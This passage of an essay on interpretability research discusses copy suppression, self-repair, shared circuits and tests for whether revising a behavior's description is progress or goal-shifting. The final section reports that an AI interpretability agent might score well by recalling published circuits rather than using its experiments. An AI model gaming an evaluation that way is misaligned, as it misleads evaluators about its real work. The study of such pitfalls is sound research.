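Copy suppression also helps explain why the model can still perform IOI after all three name movers are removed. Backup heads take over the copying, but Wang and colleagues also found that the negative heads then lowered the correct name's logit less. Copy suppression accounts for this because the negative heads suppress "Mary" only when other components predict it.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to this recovery. If $x_c$ is a head's contribution to the logit difference before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards, its share of the repair is

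$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

A head that goes from −2 to −0.5, for example, adds 1.5 to the recovery without favoring the right answer. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the recovery. When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to these heads with activity from prompts with three unrelated names, the heads attended to "Mary" and "John" about equally. They would then lower both names' scores by similar amounts, with little effect on the difference. This doesn't fully explain the 2022 finding that head 10.7 began to favor the right answer.

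Backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit. The backup heads seem to rely on a different part of the name movers' output than the part that directly raises that logit, so copy suppression does not explain them.

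Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by replacing the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

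Self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the prediction improved. Perhaps 30 percent of the effect came from layer normalization, which rescales the model's vector before the final scoring. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Small sets of MLP neurons, which differ between prompts, also contribute.

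Much self-repair is therefore not a response to anything like copying. Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair, and the 39 percent figure applies only to the negative heads in IOI.

### A new label and a new phenomenon

McDougall and colleagues replaced the label "negative name mover" with "copy suppression", which covers all kinds of words. Their work improved the account of the mechanism behind IOI by explaining why two heads reduce the model's preference for "Mary", but it did not recharacterize IOI itself. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on the same prompts and by the same margin, and the corrected conditions concerning repeated names still apply. IOI as a whole is also not an instance of copy suppression, because the term does not cover how the model detects the repeated "John" or steers the name movers away from that name.

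They did, however, identify a new phenomenon, copy suppression, in which a component lowers a token's logit when the token already appears in the text and earlier layers predict it. The second condition is internal to the network, so researchers cannot check it from the prompt alone. Copy suppression is therefore primarily a behavior of a component. To describe a behavior of the whole model, such as avoiding needless repetition, researchers would also need evidence from the outputs of intact models.

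The guess about hedging may still be right. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. But they point out that this could be a side effect, and that the reason a head forms during training may differ from its main use afterwards. The hedging guess is about the head's purpose, so it can be true alongside a description of the head's behavior.

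### Shared heads in a second task

Copy suppression describes what one head does across many kinds of text. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether most of a circuit could serve two tasks. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the color of the pencil. The prompt starts with a worked example to show that the answer should be a color.

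GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects, so the study used the larger GPT-2 Medium. It traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2 percent of heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78 percent. In both, early heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer to the output.

The other seven heads act in between. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from "John", and negative head 19.1 directly lowers the logit for "John". In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads bring information about the pencil to the last position, which directs the movers toward "blue". When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as random guessing among three colors.

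GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that it would do better if the four unused IOI heads were helping. They forced these heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 | 78.1% |
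| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment caused no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

The researchers had to know which colors were wrong to make this adjustment, so the final accuracy doesn't measure how well GPT-2 Medium could do the task unaided. But it does show that the mover heads respond to an inhibition signal about colors much as they respond to one about names. This is strong evidence for a shared mechanism. It is more convincing than the overlap alone because the researchers used one task to predict how an intervention would affect the other.

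### The case for merging the tasks

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the IOI circuit is partly a more general circuit for choosing among alternatives in the context. A researcher could go further and say that IOI and Colored Objects are one behavior that earlier researchers had split by subject matter.

The large overlap supports this, because some pairs of tasks share fewer components. Merullo and colleagues also traced a circuit for Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only 3 of its 18 components were also in the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming capitals shared 4 of 16 components with both IOI and Colored Objects.

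But the outputs on the two tasks differ too much for one description to cover both. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name on every IOI prompt but chose the right color on only half of the Colored Objects prompts, so its accuracy on the first task is a poor guide to its accuracy on the second. Repetition also has opposite effects. "John" and "pencil" each occur twice in their prompts, but the model avoids answering "John" and looks for the pencil's color. A merged description that says only that repetition guides the choice doesn't predict which of these the model will do, and one that states the effect for each kind of prompt no longer merges the two tasks.

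The overlap also depends on the model. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. If sharing heads were enough to make two tasks one behavior, these tasks would be one behavior in GPT-2 Medium and two in GPT-2 XL. The result would also depend on whether researchers count shared heads or shared functions, because several of the important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still act as movers in Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

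Four of the seven mover heads in the circuit for naming capitals also serve IOI and Colored Objects, presumably because all three tasks require the model to bring a word to the end of the prompt. Yet it would be odd to call recalling the capital of France partly the same behavior as finding an indirect object. When a model uses a component widely, the component's presence in two circuits is weaker evidence that the behaviors belong together. IOI and Colored Objects are better described as two behaviors with a partly shared mechanism.

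### Copying before suppression

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies how copying and suppression are related by testing IOI at successive training checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three began near chance at choosing between the two names, fell well below it, then recovered. At step 2,000, the smallest model picked the right name on only 31.7 percent of prompts, even though its predictions of ordinary text kept improving. In nine other training runs of that size, the average low point was 27.7 percent.

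The researchers looked for heads that caused this preference for the repeated name. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another by replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name. The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.29 to 0.80 across the three models. To check that the heads were copying, the researchers changed only the name that these heads read at the first "John". The heads then promoted the substituted name.

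Next, they found the head whose removal most weakened each finished model's preference for the right name, and traced it back through training. In the smallest model, this was head 8.9. At the low point, it put 0.9 percent of its attention on the second "John" and barely affected the logit for that name. A thousand steps later, it put 85 percent of its attention there, and by the end of training, 93 percent.

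Finally, they copied this head's final weights into the model at its low point, which raised accuracy from 31.7 to 68.7 percent. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35 to 68 percent of the gap in logit difference between the low point and the end of training. The head is not solely responsible for the recovery, though, because the fully trained models still chose correctly on 78 to 99 percent of prompts without it.

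Given these results, the description of IOI still applies to trained models, but only to them, because early in training the same prompts produce the opposite preference. A description of the behavior throughout training would have to specify the stage of training.

Dahiya and Blondin's results add to the account of copy suppression, because McDougall and colleagues could only speculate about why such heads form. One of their ideas was that the heads correct early, naive copying. Dahiya and Blondin found that copying develops first, which fits this idea well, though they do not know why it does. Another idea was that the heads prevent extreme confidence. At the low point, however, the smallest Pythia model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 percent, so there was no extreme confidence to prevent on these prompts. This is weak evidence against the second idea, since IOI prompts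 may not resemble the text the head learned from.

Copy suppression can help or hurt, depending on whether the copied word is right, so it could explain both why head 8.9 in Pythia lowers "John", the wrong answer, and why head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers "Mary", the right one. But head 8.9 may not be a copy suppression head in the strict sense. It might attend to "John" because the name is repeated, as the S-inhibition heads do, and not because earlier layers predict it. To find out, a researcher could make earlier layers predict "Mary" more strongly, without changing the prompt, and see whether the head's attention shifts to that name.

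Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 training runs, in OLMo-1B, and on the Greater-Than task. Early in training, performance improved when they replaced information that the finished model needs. They don't claim that the same circuit is responsible in each case, and the evidence for copying followed by suppression comes only from the three Pythia models.

### When a description becomes too wide

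McDougall and colleagues suggested that head 10.7 suppresses related words as well as exact copies. In 42 percent of the cases they examined, the word the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90 percent of those cases, the most suppressed word was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

This extension is useful because it predicts which other words will lose probability. A broader description, such as "the head adjusts predictions using the context", would cover more cases, but it also fits nearly every attention head. The scores for copy suppression have a milder form of this problem. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same filters to other heads in the last three layers, the filters explained more than 50 percent of many heads' effects. Head 10.7 still scored highest, and its lead over the other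 heads is better evidence for the description than its 76.9 percent score alone.

A good test uses a case where the general description and a narrower one predict different results. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, studied heads that help a model state a learned fact when the prompt contradicts it. These heads might suppress only false claims, or they might suppress copying in general. If a prompt says that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital, both descriptions predict that the heads will make "Rome" a less likely answer. If the prompt correctly says Paris, only the general description predicts that they will make "Paris" less likely. Campregher et al. found that strengthening the heads could also inhibit correct facts, which supports the general description. But the heads' behavior varied with the subject matter, especially in larger models,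 so the general description also needs qualifying.

A researcher could test head 10.7 in the same way on new text. Before measuring its output, she would use each description to predict which token it will lower most and by how much:

| Description of head 10.7 | Prediction after "All's fair in love and" |
|---|---|
| Lowers names | No particular effect |
| Lowers earlier words that the model is about to repeat | "love" falls most |
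| Lowers words from the context | Some earlier word falls |

The third description will rarely be wrong, but it doesn't specify which token will fall. She should therefore score each description by how much probability it assigns to the token that actually falls most, so that a vague prediction scores lower than a correct specific one. She should also make the same predictions for other heads. If a description does equally well for most of them, it isn't specific to head 10.7. The second description would probably predict the token well but the size of the effect poorly, because McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

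The same approach can test a proposed merger of two tasks. Suppose the researcher adds "The necklace is old" to a Colored Objects prompt before asking about the pencil. If the model uses repetition in Colored Objects to determine where to attend, the extra mention should make it answer "black" more often. In IOI, an extra mention of Mary makes the model answer "Mary" less often. A description that covers both tasks is useful only if it predicts these opposite effects from one rule.

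## Testing whether a revision is progress or moving the goalposts

A researcher who is free to change the description of a behavior can make almost any circuit fit it. She can leave out the prompts on which the circuit does badly. If the circuit explains only the choice between two names, she can say that the behavior was this choice all along. If she may do this whenever a test goes badly, no result can count against a circuit, and a high faithfulness score shows only that she kept adjusting the target until she got one.

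One of the field's own definitions, from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, requires every explanation to be falsifiable, meaning it must make predictions that could turn out false. The claim that a circuit explains whatever it reproduces makes no such predictions, so work that relies on it would not qualify.

One reason to allow revision is that the first description is a guess. Researchers write it before they know much about the model, often after trying a handful of prompts. If the guess is wrong, a rule against changing it would force them to keep explaining something the model doesn't do. Wang and colleagues named their task after a grammatical role, although their prompts could not separate role from repetition. Correcting the description was part of finding out what GPT-2 small does.

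This reply is right, but it defends only some revisions. Someone who narrows a description to hide a failure can also say that the first version was a guess. Imre Lakatos, Hasok Chang and Norbert Kerr each offer a way to tell progress from moving the goalposts, and each looks for a different fault.

### Lakatos on exceptions

Lakatos was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who worked in London. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts, follows a class that discusses a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, the conjecture says that

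$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube fits the formula, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitered corners does not, because 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One way to save the formula is to call polyhedra without holes "normal" and restrict the claim to them.

The restriction weakens the claim. If mathematicians answered every counterexample this way, they would end up claiming that the formula holds for all the solids for which it holds. The restriction also excludes some solids that fit the formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). And people who exclude the counterexamples have less reason to look for a relationship that covers them too.

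Circuit researchers would make the same empty claim if they said that, on every prompt where a circuit is faithful, it explains how the model names capitals.

But Lakatos did not want scientists to give up a theory at the first failure. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun implies that the nearest stars should seem to shift a little during the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published the theory, and Lakatos thought astronomers had been right to keep it in the meantime. He judged series of theories with a common core, which he called research programmes, rather than single theories. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

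Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return. In Lakatos's view, Marxists had only explained their failed predictions after the event.

By this standard, a researcher is at fault if her new description accommodates the mismatch but predicts nothing else that the old description would not have predicted. But Lakatos set no deadline for such predictions, and he thought that a degenerating programme could recover, so a researcher whose revision has predicted nothing so far can always ask for more time.

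### Chang on imperfect starting points

Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describes how scientists needed a reliable thermometer to study heat, but needed to know a good deal about heat to tell whether a thermometer was reliable. Circuit researchers face a similar circular problem. They need a description of the behavior to find the circuit, and they may use what they learn from the circuit to correct the description.

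Chang's answer is epistemic iteration, in which people start from an imperfect system of knowledge and use it to build a better one. In one of his examples, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel's own temperature affected the result, so he needed a vessel already as warm as the mixture, but that was the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, warming the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating the experiment.

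A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose the fluids are at 20 and 80 degrees, the mixture alone would settle at 60, and the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the reading is 58. Starting it at 58 gives 59.6, and starting it at 59.6 gives 59.92. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error, even though the experimenter started without the correct value.

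NYU's lecture slides on Chang's *Inventing Temperature* compare epistemic iteration with Newton's method, which solves equations by improving a guess step by step, with the caveat that the method can fail to settle on an answer if the first guess is poor. Chang distinguishes two kinds of success. In enrichment, people refine the original system without contradicting it. In self-correction, they use the system to discover that part of it is wrong, as he could use his scratched glasses to see the scratches. The research on IOI is closer to self-correction, because the original description led Wang and colleagues to a circuit, and the circuit gave them the idea for the prompts that showed the description's limits.

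Chang counts a change as progress if it improves a generally recognized virtue of a theory, such as accuracy, simplicity or scope. He does not measure progress by closeness to the truth, because nobody can check that directly. By his standard, a revision that improves none of these virtues would be moving the goalposts.

This standard is lenient because dropping the hard prompts usually makes a description more accurate, and often simpler, while reducing its scope. A researcher could call this progress by mentioning only the gains, so she needs to report the lost scope too.

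### Kerr on the order of events

The psychologist Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, introduced this term for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come first. FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing* gives the example of someone who finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction with a hypothesis to match. In a circuit study, a researcher might find that her circuit works only on sentences where "Mary" comes before "John", and then write that she had set out to study such sentences.

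The fault here is giving a false account of what the researcher originally set out to explain, so a researcher who revises openly does not commit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue defends a failed proof by remarking that Columbus did not reach India but did discover something interesting. Kerr would object only if Columbus had claimed to be looking for America from the start.

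Kerr listed twelve harms of the practice, including that readers don't learn what failed and that researchers adopt narrow theories that fit only one context. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) argues that critics have overstated these harms. Rubin accepts that a result cannot support a hypothesis if the result was already the reason for believing it, since that would count the same evidence twice. But suppose a study finds that eating apples improves people's mood, and the researcher then learns from earlier work that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain it. Readers can judge the hypothesis that apples improve mood by the earlier work alone, then let the new result raise their confidence, so Rubin argues that it doesn't matter when the researcher thought of the hypothesis.

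His argument applies well to some revisions. Suppose a researcher limits her description to short prompts because, according to the model's documentation, its attention heads can't attend to anything more than 1,000 tokens back. Her reason doesn't depend on her scores. But if her only reason is that the circuit scored badly on long prompts, the better score on short ones is no evidence for the new description.

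A large model has so many heads and features that a researcher can find a plausible reason for almost any restriction, and readers may not know how many other restrictions the researcher considered. Rubin had earlier concluded that researchers may leave out a hypothesis only if they tested it poorly and it has no bearing on their conclusions. The original description of a behavior will rarely meet either condition.

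An example in Rubin's online summary of *The Costs of HARKing* suggests testing the revised claim instead. Jane appears from her shooting to be a good shot who can't adjust for wind. Rubin tentatively accepts this narrower claim and wants to see her shoot on both windy and calm days.

### Two ways to raise a score without learning anything

A researcher tests two hypothetical circuits for naming capitals on equal numbers of short prompts and long ones, which put a paragraph of text before the question. The table gives logit differences, with the share of the full model's effect in brackets.

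| Prompts | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.0 | 3.8 (95%) | 6.4 (160%) |
| Long | 4.0 | 1.6 (40%) | 1.6 (40%) |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.7 (67.5%) | 4.0 (100%) |
| Average size of the error | | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Circuit A recovers 67.5 percent of the effect overall. If the researcher drops the long prompts and says she was explaining how the model answers short questions, the score rises to 95 percent. The circuit has the same parts, and she still doesn't know why it fails on long prompts. Using nine short prompts for every long one would have raised the score to 89.5 percent, even with the original description.

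She should look at the full model to decide whether the long prompts belong in the description. Its logit difference is 4.0 on both short and long prompts, so it names capitals equally well on both. The original description is therefore right, and the circuit is incomplete. If the full model had scored 4.0 on short prompts and 0.1 on long ones, the behavior would hardly occur on long prompts, and she should exclude them from the description regardless of how well the circuit did on them.

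Circuit B has a perfect ratio, although it is wrong by 2.4 on every prompt. It overshoots on short prompts and undershoots on long ones, so the errors cancel in the average. A researcher who had promised separate results for each kind of prompt would be moving the goalposts if she reported only the average. Averaging the sizes of the errors prevents this cancellation and shows that circuit B is worse than circuit A. McDougall and colleagues handled a similar problem properly by publishing both the net and the absolute figures for head 10.7's effect on the loss.

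### Five tests

The arguments above suggest five tests for a revised description.

1. **Record.** The old description and its result stay in the published account. This is Kerr's requirement, and it lets readers see what changed.
2. **Independence.** The evidence for the new description does not come from the circuit. As Colaço argued, it should come from what the full model does. Otherwise the researcher fits the description to the circuit and then cites the fit as support for both.
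3. **Prediction.** The new description correctly predicts results on prompts that nobody had run when the researcher wrote it, and the old description would have predicted something else. This is Lakatos's requirement.
4. **Loss.** If the new description covers less, or answers a different question from the one that made the behavior interesting, the researcher says so. The restriction to "normal" polyhedra and the generosity of Chang's standard both make this necessary.
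5. **Symmetry.** The researcher would have applied the same rule to a result that favored her. If she excludes long prompts because they mix several abilities, she must exclude them even when the circuit scores 99 percent on them. A researcher who re-examines only her low scores will find the mistakes that lowered them and miss the mistakes that raised them.

Failing some of these tests is more serious than failing others. A revision that has not yet predicted anything may still be correct, and other researchers can test it. But if a researcher fails Record or Symmetry, readers can't tell how much her scores mean.

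The next table applies the tests to the four main cases. For modular addition, the tests apply to the decision to keep treating it as one behavior despite the evidence for two algorithms.

| Test | In-context learning, split in two | IOI, conditions corrected | Head 10.7, renamed for copy suppression | Modular addition, kept as one behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Pass: both measures keep a name and their results | Pass: the 2022 paper reports the failures with repeated names | Pass: the head's effect in IOI is still part of the account | Pass: the description did not change |
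| Independence | Doubtful: the case for the split relied mainly on ablations, though results from intact models agree with it | Pass: the evidence is the full model's outputs | Pass, in a modified form: the evidence comes from text outside IOI | Pass: the networks answer every possible sum correctly |
| Prediction | Doubtful: later models improved on both measures together | Doubtful: the obvious new prompts are still untested | Pass: the description predicts which tokens the head lowers, though less well how strongly it attends to them | Not applicable: no unseen sums exist |
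| Loss | Pass: the change of name is explicit | Pass: the new conditions cover more prompts | Pass: the new label covers the old cases | Doubtful: the description ignores differences in the scores |
| Symmetry | Doubtful: nobody said beforehand how large a difference would justify a split | Pass: researchers also investigated a score that was too high | Doubtful: the share explained runs from 25 to 88 percent, depending on the measure | Pass: the same check would have exposed any wrong answers |

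Some of these verdicts could change. For IOI, someone could have predicted from the 2022 result with one extra mention of Mary that a second extra mention would weaken the preference further, as Nainani and colleagues later found. But nobody seems to have written this prediction down first, and it is easy to be right when predicting only that the preference will weaken. The prompts that are still untested would be a harder test.

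Independent evidence means something different for copy suppression because the new description is about an attention head. Evidence about the head has to come from inside the model, but it can still come from text outside the original task.

Modular addition does well partly because nobody revised the behavior. The argument about its algorithms does worse on Symmetry, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues judged the supposed Clock and Pizza networks to be alike despite one very large difference in their own results. It is hard to see what result would count against the claim that there is one algorithm if a difference that large does not.

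### Held-out prompts

A researcher can guard against some of these faults by setting some prompts aside before she starts. Suppose a circuit's recovery varies randomly from prompt to prompt, with every value between 0 and 100 percent equally likely, so that the average is 50 percent. If she discards the half of her working prompts with the lowest recovery, the average rises to 75 percent. On the prompts she set aside, it will still be about 50 percent, so she will know that the improvement came from the selection.

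This check would not catch the researcher who dropped all the long prompts, because her new prompts would also be short and circuit A would score 95 percent on them again. The held-out set therefore has to include the kinds of prompt she excluded and kinds she never considered. It is better if someone else writes the kinds she never considered, since she can't easily do so herself.

### Statistical tests of circuits

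Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence:* on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the full model is to outscore the circuit.
- *Independence:* after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to the full model's performance. (This is a different requirement from the second of the five tests.)
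- *Minimality:* removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing most connections that the researcher had added at random.

Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six published circuits. Two were in networks compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known, and both passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the last two. The IOI circuit failed all three, and about 20 percent of its connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Yet it was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the whole model. They conclude that such circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from arbitrary.

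The tests make it harder to present a poor circuit as a good one, but they can't detect a change of target. Shi and colleagues define a task as a set of prompts together with a score:

$$\tau = (\mathcal{D}, s)$$

A researcher who drops the long prompts has changed $\mathcal{D}$. She now has a new task and can rerun every test on it without reference to the old one. A stricter standard for the circuit would not solve this problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioral faithfulness, which concerns only outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match the model's, but they define both over a set of inputs.

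Equivalence has another weakness. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the full model's on a random prompt, a circuit passes unless there is good evidence against

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, which Shi and colleagues set at 0.1. The formula considers only which score is higher. Circuit B outscores the model on every short prompt and falls below it on every long one, so it meets the condition exactly, despite an error of 2.4 each time. A circuit that always scored 1 percent below the full model would fail.

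A circuit also passes Equivalence and Independence when the test finds no significant difference, so a researcher can make passing easier by using fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference. They also designed a test that compares the circuit with random ones, in which a small sample makes passing harder.

### Explanatory virtues

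A second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), *Evaluating Explanations*, collects virtues that philosophers of science have proposed and gives formulas for them. It distinguishes accuracy, which is how probable an explanation makes the data it was built on, from fruitfulness, which is how probable it makes data that were unavailable at the time. It compares accuracy to a machine learning model's performance on its training set, and fruitfulness to its performance on a test set. Prediction, the third of the five tests, requires fruitfulness in this sense.

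They also take up David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, no small edit to the explanation $E$ should increase

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ measures the complexity of $E$. If we use logarithms to base 2 and measure complexity in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state has to raise the first term by more than 20. Suppose the old description gave the model's actual answer a probability of 0.5 on each long prompt, and the description with the exception gives it a probability close to 1. Each long prompt then contributes about one bit, so the exception is worth adding only if it improves more than 20 such predictions.

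The comparison is fair only if it uses the same prompts for both descriptions. Each prompt adds the logarithm of a probability to the first term, and that logarithm is never positive. Removing a prompt therefore can't lower the total, so the new description can score higher just because it was tested on fewer prompts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a measure of how ad hoc a change is, based on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler:

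$$\text{Adhoc} = P(H) - P(H \mid E, B)$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the researcher adds to deal with awkward data, $E$ is the original explanation and $B$ is the background theory. Suppose $H$ is "the model can't use distant text". She would give it a probability of 30 percent if she knew nothing about this model, and 10 percent given what she does know, so the change scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If she knows that the heads have a short window, the 10 percent might instead be 90 percent, and the score would be −0.6.

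Under their verbal definition, a change is ad hoc if neither the explanation nor the background theory provides evidence for it. But under their formula, a change with no evidence for or against it scores zero, so it does not count as ad hoc. Someone also has to supply the probabilities, often the researcher who wants to make the change. The measure is more useful as a prompt to ask what evidence supports a revision than as a score to report.

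### Preregistration

In preregistration, a researcher publishes a dated plan before she collects any data. For a circuit study, the plan could specify the prompts, metric, contrast and thresholds, as the specification for IOI does. Readers could then check Record and Symmetry by comparing the plan with the paper. The researcher could still revise the description, but she would have to do so openly.

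Preregistration seems to be rare in circuit research, and it would give weaker protection there than in medicine. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, run the experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day, whereas a doctor can't secretly complete a clinical trial before registering it. The commitment would be stronger if it covered something the researcher can't have tested, such as prompts that another group is still writing or a model that has not finished training.

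### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a first description as settled. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that studies the parts of a known circuit and describes what each one does. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, proposes hypotheses and tests them by writing its own prompts and choosing patching experiments. To grade the agent, the researchers had GPT-5 compare its descriptions with those in published studies of six circuits.

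An agent scored against published descriptions loses points when it corrects one of them. Earlier researchers labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support the label. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. They found similar discrepancies in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box.

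Grading against the answer key also gives no credit for good experiments. The agent tested one head from the IOI circuit on a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client, to see whether the head works only for people. Such prompts could reveal that the published description is too narrow, but an agent that never asked the question could get the same mark.

An agent may score well by recalling a published circuit rather than by doing research. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory. To test whether the agent relied on this knowledge, they mixed randomly shuffled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled, so it did use the evidence. With less shuffling, its accuracy hardly changed, either because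 it could still recognize the pattern or because it remembered the answer. If later agents also learn published circuits during training, they may repeat an old description even when their own experiments support a different one.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to evaluate the agent without reference answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's predictions. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit, used the change in predictions as the distance between the two heads, and checked whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to the rest. The score runs from −1 to 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. On three of the five tasks, the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups, though picking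 the best of many runs favors those that scored well by chance.

The swap test can show that the members of a published group don't belong together, but it can't show that the group has the wrong label, because the score ignores labels. It also uses only prompts from the original task, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had misstated the conditions under which the behavior occurs. Part of the evidence for the test is that groupings closer to the published ones tend to score higher, which again relies on the published groupings being correct. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

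A better grading scheme would let an agent challenge the answer key. If the agent's description of head 2.6 differed from the published one, the grader could use each description to predict which token the head attends to in text that neither was based on, then give the mark to the more accurate one.
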